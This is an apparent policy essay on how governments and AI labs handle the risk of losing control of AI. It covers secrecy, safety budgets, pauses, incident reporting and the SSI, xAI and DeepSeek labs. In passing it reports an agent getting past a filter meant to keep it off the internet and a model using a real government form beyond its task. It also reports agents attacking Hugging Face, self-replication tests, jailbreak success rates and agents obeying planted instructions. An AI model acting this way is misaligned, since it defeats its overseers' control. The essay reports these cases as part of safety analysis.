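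In December 2026 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that affect some encryption now in use. Officials did not name the companies or describe the findings. Anthropic had published some theoretical results about encryption earlier that week, but an official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The findings were clearly worth hiding, because a published method could have exposed messages, bank records and military traffic before anyone had replaced the software.

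The government still told people to move to newer encryption standards, and companies including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft endorsed the advice. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that officials had briefed him and that it was "a big deal", as the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. His account gave outsiders some independent reason to believe the NSA.

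### What secrecy costs

The same warning left people unsure how worried to be. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the change, while a joint statement from the NSA and two other offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The statements are compatible, because secrets on military networks must stay safe for decades and an enemy can store them now to read later. But a hospital deciding whether to spend money this year cannot check the judgement behind them.

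Secret technical work also gets no outside correction. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting officials with legal authority listen in. The NSA had designed it and kept its cipher classified. A few invited experts examined the cipher and found no serious weakness. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, got hold of a device that used the same system and showed that a user could defeat the part that let officials listen. That flaw was outside the cipher the experts had examined. Astra's American reviewers may not have made a similar mistake, but outside researchers can't check their work.

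The NSA poses a further difficulty because it breaks into computers as well as defending them. It reportedly exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool it used. In 2017 the WannaCry attack used that tool to disable more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. If the NSA finds that a model is exceptionally good at hacking, it has a duty to warn people but also a reason to keep that ability for itself. Executive Order 14409 therefore gives the NSA a conflict like the one that led Congress to split the Atomic Energy Commission.

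Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. The NSA could keep its test questions secret while the White House published the rules of the scheme, the names of the models it had reviewed and whether each had crossed the threshold. Britain's reports come closer to this, and its testers still seem to get access to the same American models.

### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who worked as a White House lawyer under President Biden, explains why secrecy and AI are a particularly bad combination. National security agencies are a black box because outsiders cannot see what they do or why. Many AI systems are black boxes too, because even their makers can't fully explain how they reach an answer. When a secret agency uses such a system, each kind of opacity makes the other harder to deal with.

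If a classified model wrongly identifies a group of people as a threat, the analyst using it may know only that the model produced the answer. If an analyst had made the judgement without AI, an inspector general or a congressional committee could have questioned the analyst and read the reasoning. Outside researchers have the best chance of finding out why the model was wrong, but secrecy keeps most of them away. Deeks writes about spies and soldiers using AI, and is concerned with whether officials obey the law, act competently and can justify what they do. Her argument applies at least as strongly to a secret project that builds the models, since its staff would be studying a system they did not understand, without help from most of the people who might understand it.

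Deeks sees some hope, because secret agencies face checks besides Congress and the courts. Technology companies can refuse to take part, and foreign allies can withhold help from a partner whose conduct they distrust. There are examples of both checks in AI. Anthropic refused two uses of Claude, and British officials published an unflattering result about an American model. If a state built its own models in secret, there would be no company to refuse. The state could also keep allied testers away from the model, or let them test it only if they published nothing.

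She has also suggested treating the riskiest military and intelligence uses of AI somewhat like covert action. American law requires the president to approve each covert operation in writing and to inform the intelligence committees of Congress, or in exceptional cases only eight senior members. A similar rule for classified models would at least make one elected person answerable for their use. It would work less well as a test of whether a model was safe, because the members of Congress would hear about the model from the people who wanted it, could not discuss it with outside experts without a clearance, and would have few staff able to tell a sound evaluation from a poor one.

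## Whether governments care more than companies about losing control of AI

Testing a model reduces risk only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. So far, companies have described loss of control more plainly than most governments and have halted their own work more often, although one might expect a government to act more readily because it has a whole country to protect. Companies can halt only their own work, while governments can also make others halt.

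### Who bears the cost of a catastrophe

A company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it listed, could gain $100 billion by skipping a safety test, but skipping it might lead to an accident that killed a million people. Courts could take everything the company owned but nothing more, so skipping the test would benefit shareholders on average if the chance of an accident were below 5%. American regulators value a life saved at about $13 million, so a million deaths would be a $13 trillion loss. A government that counted the whole loss would refuse the gamble if the chance of an accident were above about 0.8%.

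The result is different if most of the victims live abroad. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so an accident that killed a million people spread evenly around the world would kill about 42,000 Americans. A US government that cared only about its own citizens would put the loss at about $550 billion and accept up to an 18% risk of the accident, far more than the company would if foreign families could sue it. Real governments care somewhat about foreigners and more about foreign retaliation, but the example shows that a state is more careful than a company only if it counts most of the harm.

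Governments also want power over their rivals, which raises e in the race model and reduces safety. They can hide bad news better than companies can because they can imprison people who reveal it. The officials who decide also do not personally bear the consequences of a disaster. For example, a minister who expects to leave office in two years has little to lose from a disaster ten years from now.

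### What officials and executives say

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in November 2023. They agreed that AI could cause serious harm if it did not follow human intentions. Since then, their officials have described this danger very differently.

On 4 October 2026 President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the US stock-market regulator, chairs it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump told the task force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of all Americans. The vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission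 and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He argued that being first would put the United States in a better position to deal with AI's dangers, especially those from its adversaries. The argument is reasonable for hostile states that might use AI for cyberattacks. It is weaker for loss of control, because the leading country would probably be the first to build a system it could not control, and its lead would help only if it used some of it to take precautions.

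Other officials have been more dismissive. When AI researchers and executives called for a slowdown in September, Trump replied that only very negative forces talked about such dangers, according to 444's *Trump az amerikai hírszerzés vezetőjét nevezte ki AI-cárnak* (2026), a Hungarian article based on the Guardian's reporting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called warnings of existential risk alarmist, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Clayton told senators at his confirmation hearing that AI was both an opportunity and a threat, and that it was better to try to keep hold of it.

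The task force has put loss of control on its agenda, though in vague terms. At its first meeting, on 15 October, it asked the president's science advisers to report on three kinds of risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". "Model control" could mean keeping a model obedient or deciding who may have it. The task force must also write its own report within 120 days. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from the first meeting, which makes the report due in February 2027. The report must cover AI's risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

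The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Its founding memo, as summarised in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, is concerned with people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents, criminal gangs and fraudsters. The concerns listed there do not include a model that misbehaves without anyone misusing it.

Britain has been more explicit, listing loss of control among the subjects its AI Safety Institute would study when it founded the institute in 2023. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security, but the institute kept its research on loss of control.

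Chinese officials have described the danger of losing control of AI most vividly. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which listed the risk that AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from people. The second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In March 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman warned that unrestricted military use of AI could let the technology run out of control. He was criticising the United States, and a country that is behind in AI has an interest in persuading the leader to be cautious.

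The companies have a similar credibility problem. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had started this with an essay that proposed putting outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace across the industry and seeking international cooperation. Employees of AI companies made their own case in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. A general slowdown would protect the leading companies, and a company that warns its shareholders of a danger is harder to sue if it happens. But talk of catastrophe also invites lawsuits and regulation, so the executives probably believe at least some of what they say.

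### Money and staff

| Body | Purpose | Money |
|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | Testing and safety research | About £66 million a year (2025) |
| British Ministry of Defence | A network that uses AI to find and strike targets | Over £1 billion, for delivery by 2027 |
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Testing and standards | Up to $10 million from Congress (2024) |
| Pentagon | Autonomous systems | $13.4 billion requested for 2026 |

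The military figures include drones, vehicles and communications as well as software, so the gaps in the table exaggerate the difference in priorities. Even so, the Pentagon's request was more than a thousand times the testers' budget. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), based on interviews with practitioners, describes the US government's AI teams as small and overextended, with most of the relevant experts outside government.

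The British institute spends some of its money directly on loss of control. For *RepliBench* (2025), the institute's researchers studied whether a model could spread without permission. They wrote 65 tests, in 20 groups, of the skills needed to obtain money and computing power, steal model weights, install a copy on another machine and keep it running. In 15 of the groups, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of passing within ten attempts. The researchers concluded that models could not yet replicate themselves in practice, but the models they tested were much weaker than those of late 2026. In 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund to which Amazon and Anthropic contributed.

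China set up an AI safety association in 2025 as its counterpart to these institutes. It connects existing laboratories and universities and has published no budget.

No lab publishes a full account of its safety spending, so government and company spending are hard to compare. If Anthropic devoted 1% of the at least $5.9 billion it spent on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026 to safety, that would be at least $59 million, more than the British institute's budget for the same six months. But companies' pledges don't reliably show what they spend. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported the next year, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, that the team had never received that computing power.

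### Rules that bind the speaker

MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* quotes Clayton as saying that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat". The rules he has in mind would restrain companies. The task force is considering whether labs should be legally required to report breaches, and the White House has considered giving its voluntary accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Kupor said the government would not just "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. But officials cited by the Wall Street Journal said the task force would leave managing risk mainly to industry, according to Hindustan Times. Congress has passed no broad AI law, and the October meeting did not discuss one.

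Clayton compared the government's task to its early work on aviation, when it "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The comparison is less encouraging than he intended, because in 1996, after an airliner crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the regulator's duties and made safety its highest priority. Congress had split the Atomic Energy Commission for a similar reason.

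The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires people to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and use. It is a departmental policy, so a defense secretary can rewrite it and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive it. Britain's defence ministry adopted a similar internal directive on dependable AI in 2024. In February 2026, 35 countries endorsed a declaration on responsible military AI in Spain, but the United States and China did not sign it.

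China's AI rules are strict but leave out the state's most sensitive work. Since 2023 companies have had to meet security requirements before offering generative AI to the public. The rules do not cover models that an organisation keeps from the public, which exempts military laboratories and a company's internal research, where a new model might first get out of control. Reuters found that about a dozen Chinese military procurement notices in 2025 mentioned DeepSeek's models. The notices include little about what limits, if any, commanders place on the models.

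Britain's government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but its list of AI plans in September 2026 did not include a bill.

The labs have tried to bind themselves, with mixed results. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its safety framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. The government makes the same argument about China, and the race model supports it in both cases if the rivals really are close and reckless. Anthropic made the change on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, but there is no evidence that one caused the other.

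Congress may care more about binding rules than the executive does. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November's elections. He thought an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to bring it to a vote, but not the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a Trump veto. He also cited polling in which four in five Americans wanted AI safety rules even if they slowed development.

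### Willingness to stop

The labs' pauses are better evidence of how much they care about losing control than their essays are, because pauses cost money. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended for two weeks the training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September one of its agents got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models had tools. The Wall Street Journal reported that it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

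Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills in August and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Meta said it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

These pauses were short, and most followed an embarrassing incident. OpenAI went on to release GPT-6.2 in the autumn. But it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while it was falling behind its revenue plan, and no regulator had ordered it to. A company that cared only about its next quarter would probably have released the model.

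American officials reject a pause. Clayton said that no American should think a pause is "a good strategy" while other countries carried on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Kupor said there was "no magical kill switch" that would stop adversaries from advancing. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science advisers, supported a slowdown by the labs and told their leaders to stop pretending they needed permission. This leaves restraint to the companies, although competition makes it hard for any of them to stop alone.

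Governments have stopped risky work that they paid for. In October 2014, after safety lapses with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government suspended new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the suspension in December 2017, more than three years later. No AI lab has paused for nearly as long. But the virus experiments promised no military advantage, and no rival was racing to finish them. The US government can also stop private companies' AI. In June 2026, its export restrictions led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

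An agreement with China would weaken the main argument against stopping. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. An incident channel would be useful if a model escaped, because the model could reach computers in either country within hours, and each government might otherwise suspect the other of an attack. But the announcement did not commit either country to slow down or to admit inspectors. The previous administration held only one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024, though the two countries agreed that November that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

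### Conduct after an incident

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form online and used that. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) says that none of the applications was processed and that Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government, though the last applications were weeks old by then.

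The task force quickly warned labs that it would not tolerate late notification, and Clayton said that Anthropic had to help the affected organisations fix their systems. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said. The day after the task force's first meeting, the government's standards agency, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency published voluntary advice on handling incidents during training. The accord's signatories have since agreed to announce, by 31 December 2026, how they will monitor their models' alignment and keep them out of systems they should not enter, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. These practical steps against loss of control came from a government whose leaders play down the danger.

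They also depend on Emil Michael, Amodei's opponent in the dispute over Claude. The task force chose him to design the reporting system. If a lab reports that a model the Pentagon wants has disobeyed its operators, the report will go through a process designed by an official with reason to play it down. A lab bidding for his contracts may also hesitate to send the report.

Companies have more freedom to stay silent than their recent disclosures suggest. LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that OpenAI might have had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face breach. Chinese law is stricter. Since November 2025, it has required operators of computer networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. But outsiders can't learn from these reports unless officials decide to publish them.

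No government is known to have published a similar account of one of its own AI agents acting without instructions. Either no such incidents have happened, nobody has noticed them, or officials have kept them secret.

### The agencies that test and the agencies that pay

A government's safety staff and armed forces often want different things, so averaging their attitudes is misleading. War on the Rocks reports that a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 told security agencies to adopt advanced AI faster while also protecting it. Lawfare reports that Hegseth has said the Pentagon will not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The table therefore separates government bodies by role.

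| | Safety agencies | Agencies that buy or use AI | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they say | Britain's institute studies loss of control openly | Hegseth ranks delay above imperfect alignment as a risk | Several leaders call for a slower pace |
| Money for safety | Tens of millions at most | Little that is visible | Undisclosed |
| Limits on themselves | They do not build frontier models | Internal directives that ministers can rewrite | Frameworks that the company can rewrite |
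| Stopping | They cannot halt a release | No known pause of their own AI work | Pauses lasting weeks |
| After an incident | Britain publishes some findings | No known public reports about their own agents | Disclosure, sometimes late |

If the state took over funding frontier AI, the money would probably come from the agencies in the middle column, or at least from the same ministers. On the public evidence, these agencies care less about loss of control than their own governments' testers or the leading labs do. But governments do not yet build frontier models, so they have had no occasion to pause one. An official who had to explain a runaway model to the president might quickly become cautious, as OpenAI did after Hugging Face.

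Governments could also behave better or worse in secret than their public statements suggest. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, and the government spent money out of public view to keep anyone from setting them off without authorization. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that the Air Force kept the equivalent codes on its long-range Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, because commanders feared that the locks would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

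## AI labs whose backers do not need early profit: Safe Superintelligence, xAI and DeepSeek

A lab funded out of conviction has no launch date to meet, so in principle it can take as long as safety work needs. This is attractive given how commercial labs have behaved. In May 2024, according to the Washington Post, OpenAI's testers had about a week to check its GPT-4o model for dangerous abilities before an already scheduled launch. Jan Leike, who resigned that month as joint head of OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

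Three labs are close enough to being free of pressure for early profit to test the idea. Investors in Safe Superintelligence agreed to wait for a product, Elon Musk can fund xAI with money from SpaceX, and a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek. None is a pure case, because Safe Superintelligence's investors still hope for a return and the other two labs sell access to their models.

### Safe Superintelligence

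Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy. In its founding statement, SSI promised "one goal and one product" and said its business model left safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". But it also planned to advance its models' abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

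Critics soon noticed the word "short-term". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc* asked whether the founders still intended to profit immensely from AGI. Hetzner (2024) wrote in Fortune that it was unclear how SSI would pay its bills and earn its investors a return. When an interviewer raised the question in November 2025, Sutskever said that SSI would concentrate on research and the money would follow.

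Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reported that SSI raised $1 billion within four months, later reached a valuation of $32 billion, and then received another $5 billion from Nvidia. SSI's total of $8 billion would pay for only about eight months of Anthropic's computing for research, training and its own use of Claude. Nvidia also has a commercial motive, since Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* expected SSI to return the money by buying Nvidia's processors.

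Sutskever has resisted some of the pressure that comes with this money. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025 and hired Gross after Sutskever refused. In August 2026 Globes reported that investors were pressing for progress towards a product, and one investor, Gavin Baker, said that SSI would launch its first model within days. But by 14 November the company had released no model, product or research paper, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch (2026), which estimated a 5% chance of any release or public demonstration before the end of the year. On this evidence the founders kept their promise about commercial pressure.

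Outsiders cannot tell whether the work is safer as a result, because SSI has published no safety framework or test results. NVIDIA, after what it called rare access to the research, described it as a route to "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence", but it was announcing its own investment at the time. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* noted that Sutskever told reporters in 2024 that he meant "safe like nuclear safety". Outsiders can take water samples near the US Navy's reactors, but they have no similar way to check SSI's work.

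Sutskever said in 2024 that SSI would build no products on the way to superintelligence, but he has since changed his mind. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even a "straight shot" would involve gradual release. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, a blogger's summary, reports that SSI was considering a product, partly because superintelligence might take a long time. Patel had argued that aeroplanes and Linux became safer because people used them, found the faults and fixed them. If he is right, a lab that releases nothing loses one of the best ways to find its mistakes, though it also gives criminals less to misuse.

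A lab that releases nothing can still cause an accident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were part of a test inside OpenAI. OpenAI has also disclosed that outside testing of one model finished only after "some period of broad internal use", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies. All of SSI's work happens at that internal stage. Globes also reported a rumour that SSI's model changes its own weights as it reads. If that is true, the model would no longer be the one tested a month after a safety test.

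### xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023, a few months after he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The company used about $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2025, according to Bloomberg. In February 2026 SpaceX, which Musk also controls, bought it with shares, valuing xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses can therefore cover the losses of Grok, xAI's chatbot, for as long as Musk wishes. Some outlets now call the lab SpaceXAI, including MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East in *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

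xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, the year in which Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

xAI's draft safety framework of February 2025 applied only to future models, and the company missed its own three-month deadline for the final version, which it published that August. For loss of control, the framework relied largely on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. xAI would release a model that lied in fewer than half of the test's cases. Grok 4 lied in 43% of them, and Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, reached 49% in one of its modes. The limit is so close to what xAI's models already do that it restrains them very little. The framework also names nobody with the authority to stop a release, and the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers judged its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

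Grok has misbehaved in public several times. In May 2025 it brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions and began publishing them. On 8 July, after another change had told Grok not to fear causing offence, it praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologised and said the faulty instructions had been active for 16 hours. It released Grok 4 on 9 July and published the model's system card six weeks later. The Pentagon still allowed Grok onto its classified networks.

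The most harmful episode began in late December 2025, when users of X got Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 appeared to show children. xAI first restricted the tool to paying customers. In mid-January it said it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot, and British and Californian officials had opened investigations.

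CNN reported that month that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left. In February a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at the company, and Musk replied that safety was everyone's job there. The US Navy's reactor programme, by contrast, makes one director answerable for safety.

Freedom from the need for profit does not explain all of this. The image tool attracted users, and restricting it to subscribers gave people a reason to pay. But Musk did not need that income, and no one inside the company could overrule him. Grok changed because of pressure from governments and the public, who could see what it was producing. They would have had much less evidence if xAI had kept the model to itself or sold it only to an army.

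### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money and a large stock of Nvidia chips. In 2024 he told a Chinese interviewer that money had never been the problem, but American restrictions on chips were. Company records in early 2025 showed that he controlled about 84% of the lab. DeepSeek gives away its models' weights and charges little for access, which a company under pressure to profit quickly might not do.

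DeepSeek has no published safety framework. It signed a set of voluntary Chinese commitments in December 2024, and in September 2025 it published safety tests of its R1 model alongside a paper in *Nature*. It rated R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. The rating was much better with DeepSeek's filters switched on, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filters out.

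Outsiders have tested DeepSeek's models thoroughly because they need no permission. In January 2025 researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automatic method of bypassing safeguards to try 50 harmful requests on R1, and all 50 worked. The method worked 86% of the time on OpenAI's older GPT-4o but only 26% on its newer o1-preview. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, later found an even wider gap between DeepSeek's models and American ones. It also reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI works for a government that wants American models to win, but laboratories anywhere can repeat its tests.

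Hedge fund money may protect DeepSeek from impatient investors, but it has not kept the Chinese state from getting involved. Liang met China's premier and then President Xi in early 2025, and The Information reported that some of his staff had to hand in their passports. The Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the lab to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical failures delayed the model.

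State influence may also affect the code a model writes. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time when a request had no political content. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27%. CrowdStrike suggested, without proof, that this might be a side effect of training R1 to follow official political views, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. It did not think DeepSeek had done this deliberately.

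### The same measures for six labs

| | Safety framework | System card at release | Outside evaluators | Safety staff | Response to incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | None | No release yet | None known | Unknown, among more than 50 employees | No known incident |
| xAI | Since August 2025 | Six weeks late for Grok 4 | Little disclosed | Small, with recent departures | Apologies, and fixes under public pressure |
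| DeepSeek | None | Technical papers with little on dangers | Anyone, after release | Unknown | Closed a database leak quickly, but told Italy's regulator that European law did not apply to it |
| OpenAI | Yes | Usually, but none for GPT-4.1 | Several, some of them paid by OpenAI | Substantial, though it disbanded one team in 2024 | Pauses and a technical report on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Several | Substantial | Pauses, and disclosure that was sometimes late |
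| Google DeepMind | Yes | Three weeks late for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Several, some of them paid by Google | Substantial | Mostly in court, over alleged harm to chatbot users |

The commercial labs do better on every measure that outsiders can check, though two of them have also released models without a system card. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. By December OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of this, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #197*. He had earlier called the evaluators "somewhat embedded". OpenAI also released Astra later than Sam Altman had hoped, after pausing some work on it to add safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*. Neither xAI nor DeepSeek is known to have delayed a model for safety.

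### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest attempt to compare labs' safety practices. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey up to 3 June, and organised it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded each company in the domains they knew, and each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain and then across domains.

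| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | F | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D | D- |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

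The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave xAI and DeepSeek each a D overall, and both have since fallen to an F. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. SSI has no grade because the index mainly covers companies that have released leading models.

A lab's grade in the AI Safety Index is a poor guide to how safely its models behave. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores do not certify safe behavior. The institute that publishes the index concedes that it cannot verify what companies report and has trouble telling a secretive company from a careless one. Two reviewers praised OpenAI's risk assessment as the broadest a few weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

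The institute is also an advocate, and its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence that the institute organised. Both indicators fall under information sharing, and dropping that domain would leave the five companies in the same order.

The index's publishers wrote that competition may reward profits over safety, and that they want the index to create "reputational pressure" in the other direction. That pressure depends on a lab's owner caring about a bad grade. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but not for this one.

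The index does contain evidence for SSI's view of commercial pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, and some made the promise depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. But a founder who needed no revenue could also weaken or abandon such a promise for fear of losing the race.

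### Why the evidence is thin

Comparing labs within one country removes some of the differences in law and politics. xAI came last among the five American companies in the index, and DeepSeek came last among the three Chinese ones, with 0.47 against 0.88 for Z.ai and 0.87 for Alibaba Cloud. If funding made no difference and the order were random, both conviction-funded labs would come last in their countries one time in fifteen (1/5 × 1/3). The result is mildly suggestive, but the pattern was noticed after seeing the grades, and a single scandal at xAI accounts for part of it.

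Needing customers does not make a lab careful either. Mistral, a French company that sells its models to businesses and armed forces, scored 0.33, the lowest of the nine labs.

The Chinese grades are also hard to interpret. According to the institute, they largely reflect China's regulations, because companies there tend to follow official rules instead of publishing their own. Its reviewers disagreed about how to grade DeepSeek's treatment of whistleblowers. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation.

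SSI would be the best test because it is the only one of the three without a product, but a lab without products must disclose almost nothing. It has no users to report faults, no system cards and, as a private company, no public shareholders to inform. More cases are on the way. According to Singh, The Economist counted 29 research labs founded over two years, with $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and just over half had published any code.

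### Binding the founders

SSI, xAI and DeepSeek have announced no structure that would let anyone overrule Sutskever, Musk or Liang on safety, whereas three older labs tried to create similar checks on their own leaders.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders wanted to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which is close to what SSI promised nine years later. Donors gave much less than the $1 billion they had pledged. In 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing, so it set up a company that limited its first investors' profits to 100 times their stake. The nonprofit's board kept full legal control of the company.

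The board used that power in November 2023, when four of its six members, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever and two of the others lost their board seats. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not have kept the company running without staff or money.

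State officials later preserved part of the structure. OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. That October it removed the limit on profits and became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares, the right to appoint directors and a safety committee that can halt a release. But OpenAI's leaders can still override the staff group that advises them on safety, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained about.

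DeepMind's founders sold their lab to Google in 2014 and then negotiated for years to make it more legally independent. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. The institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release against the executives' wishes.

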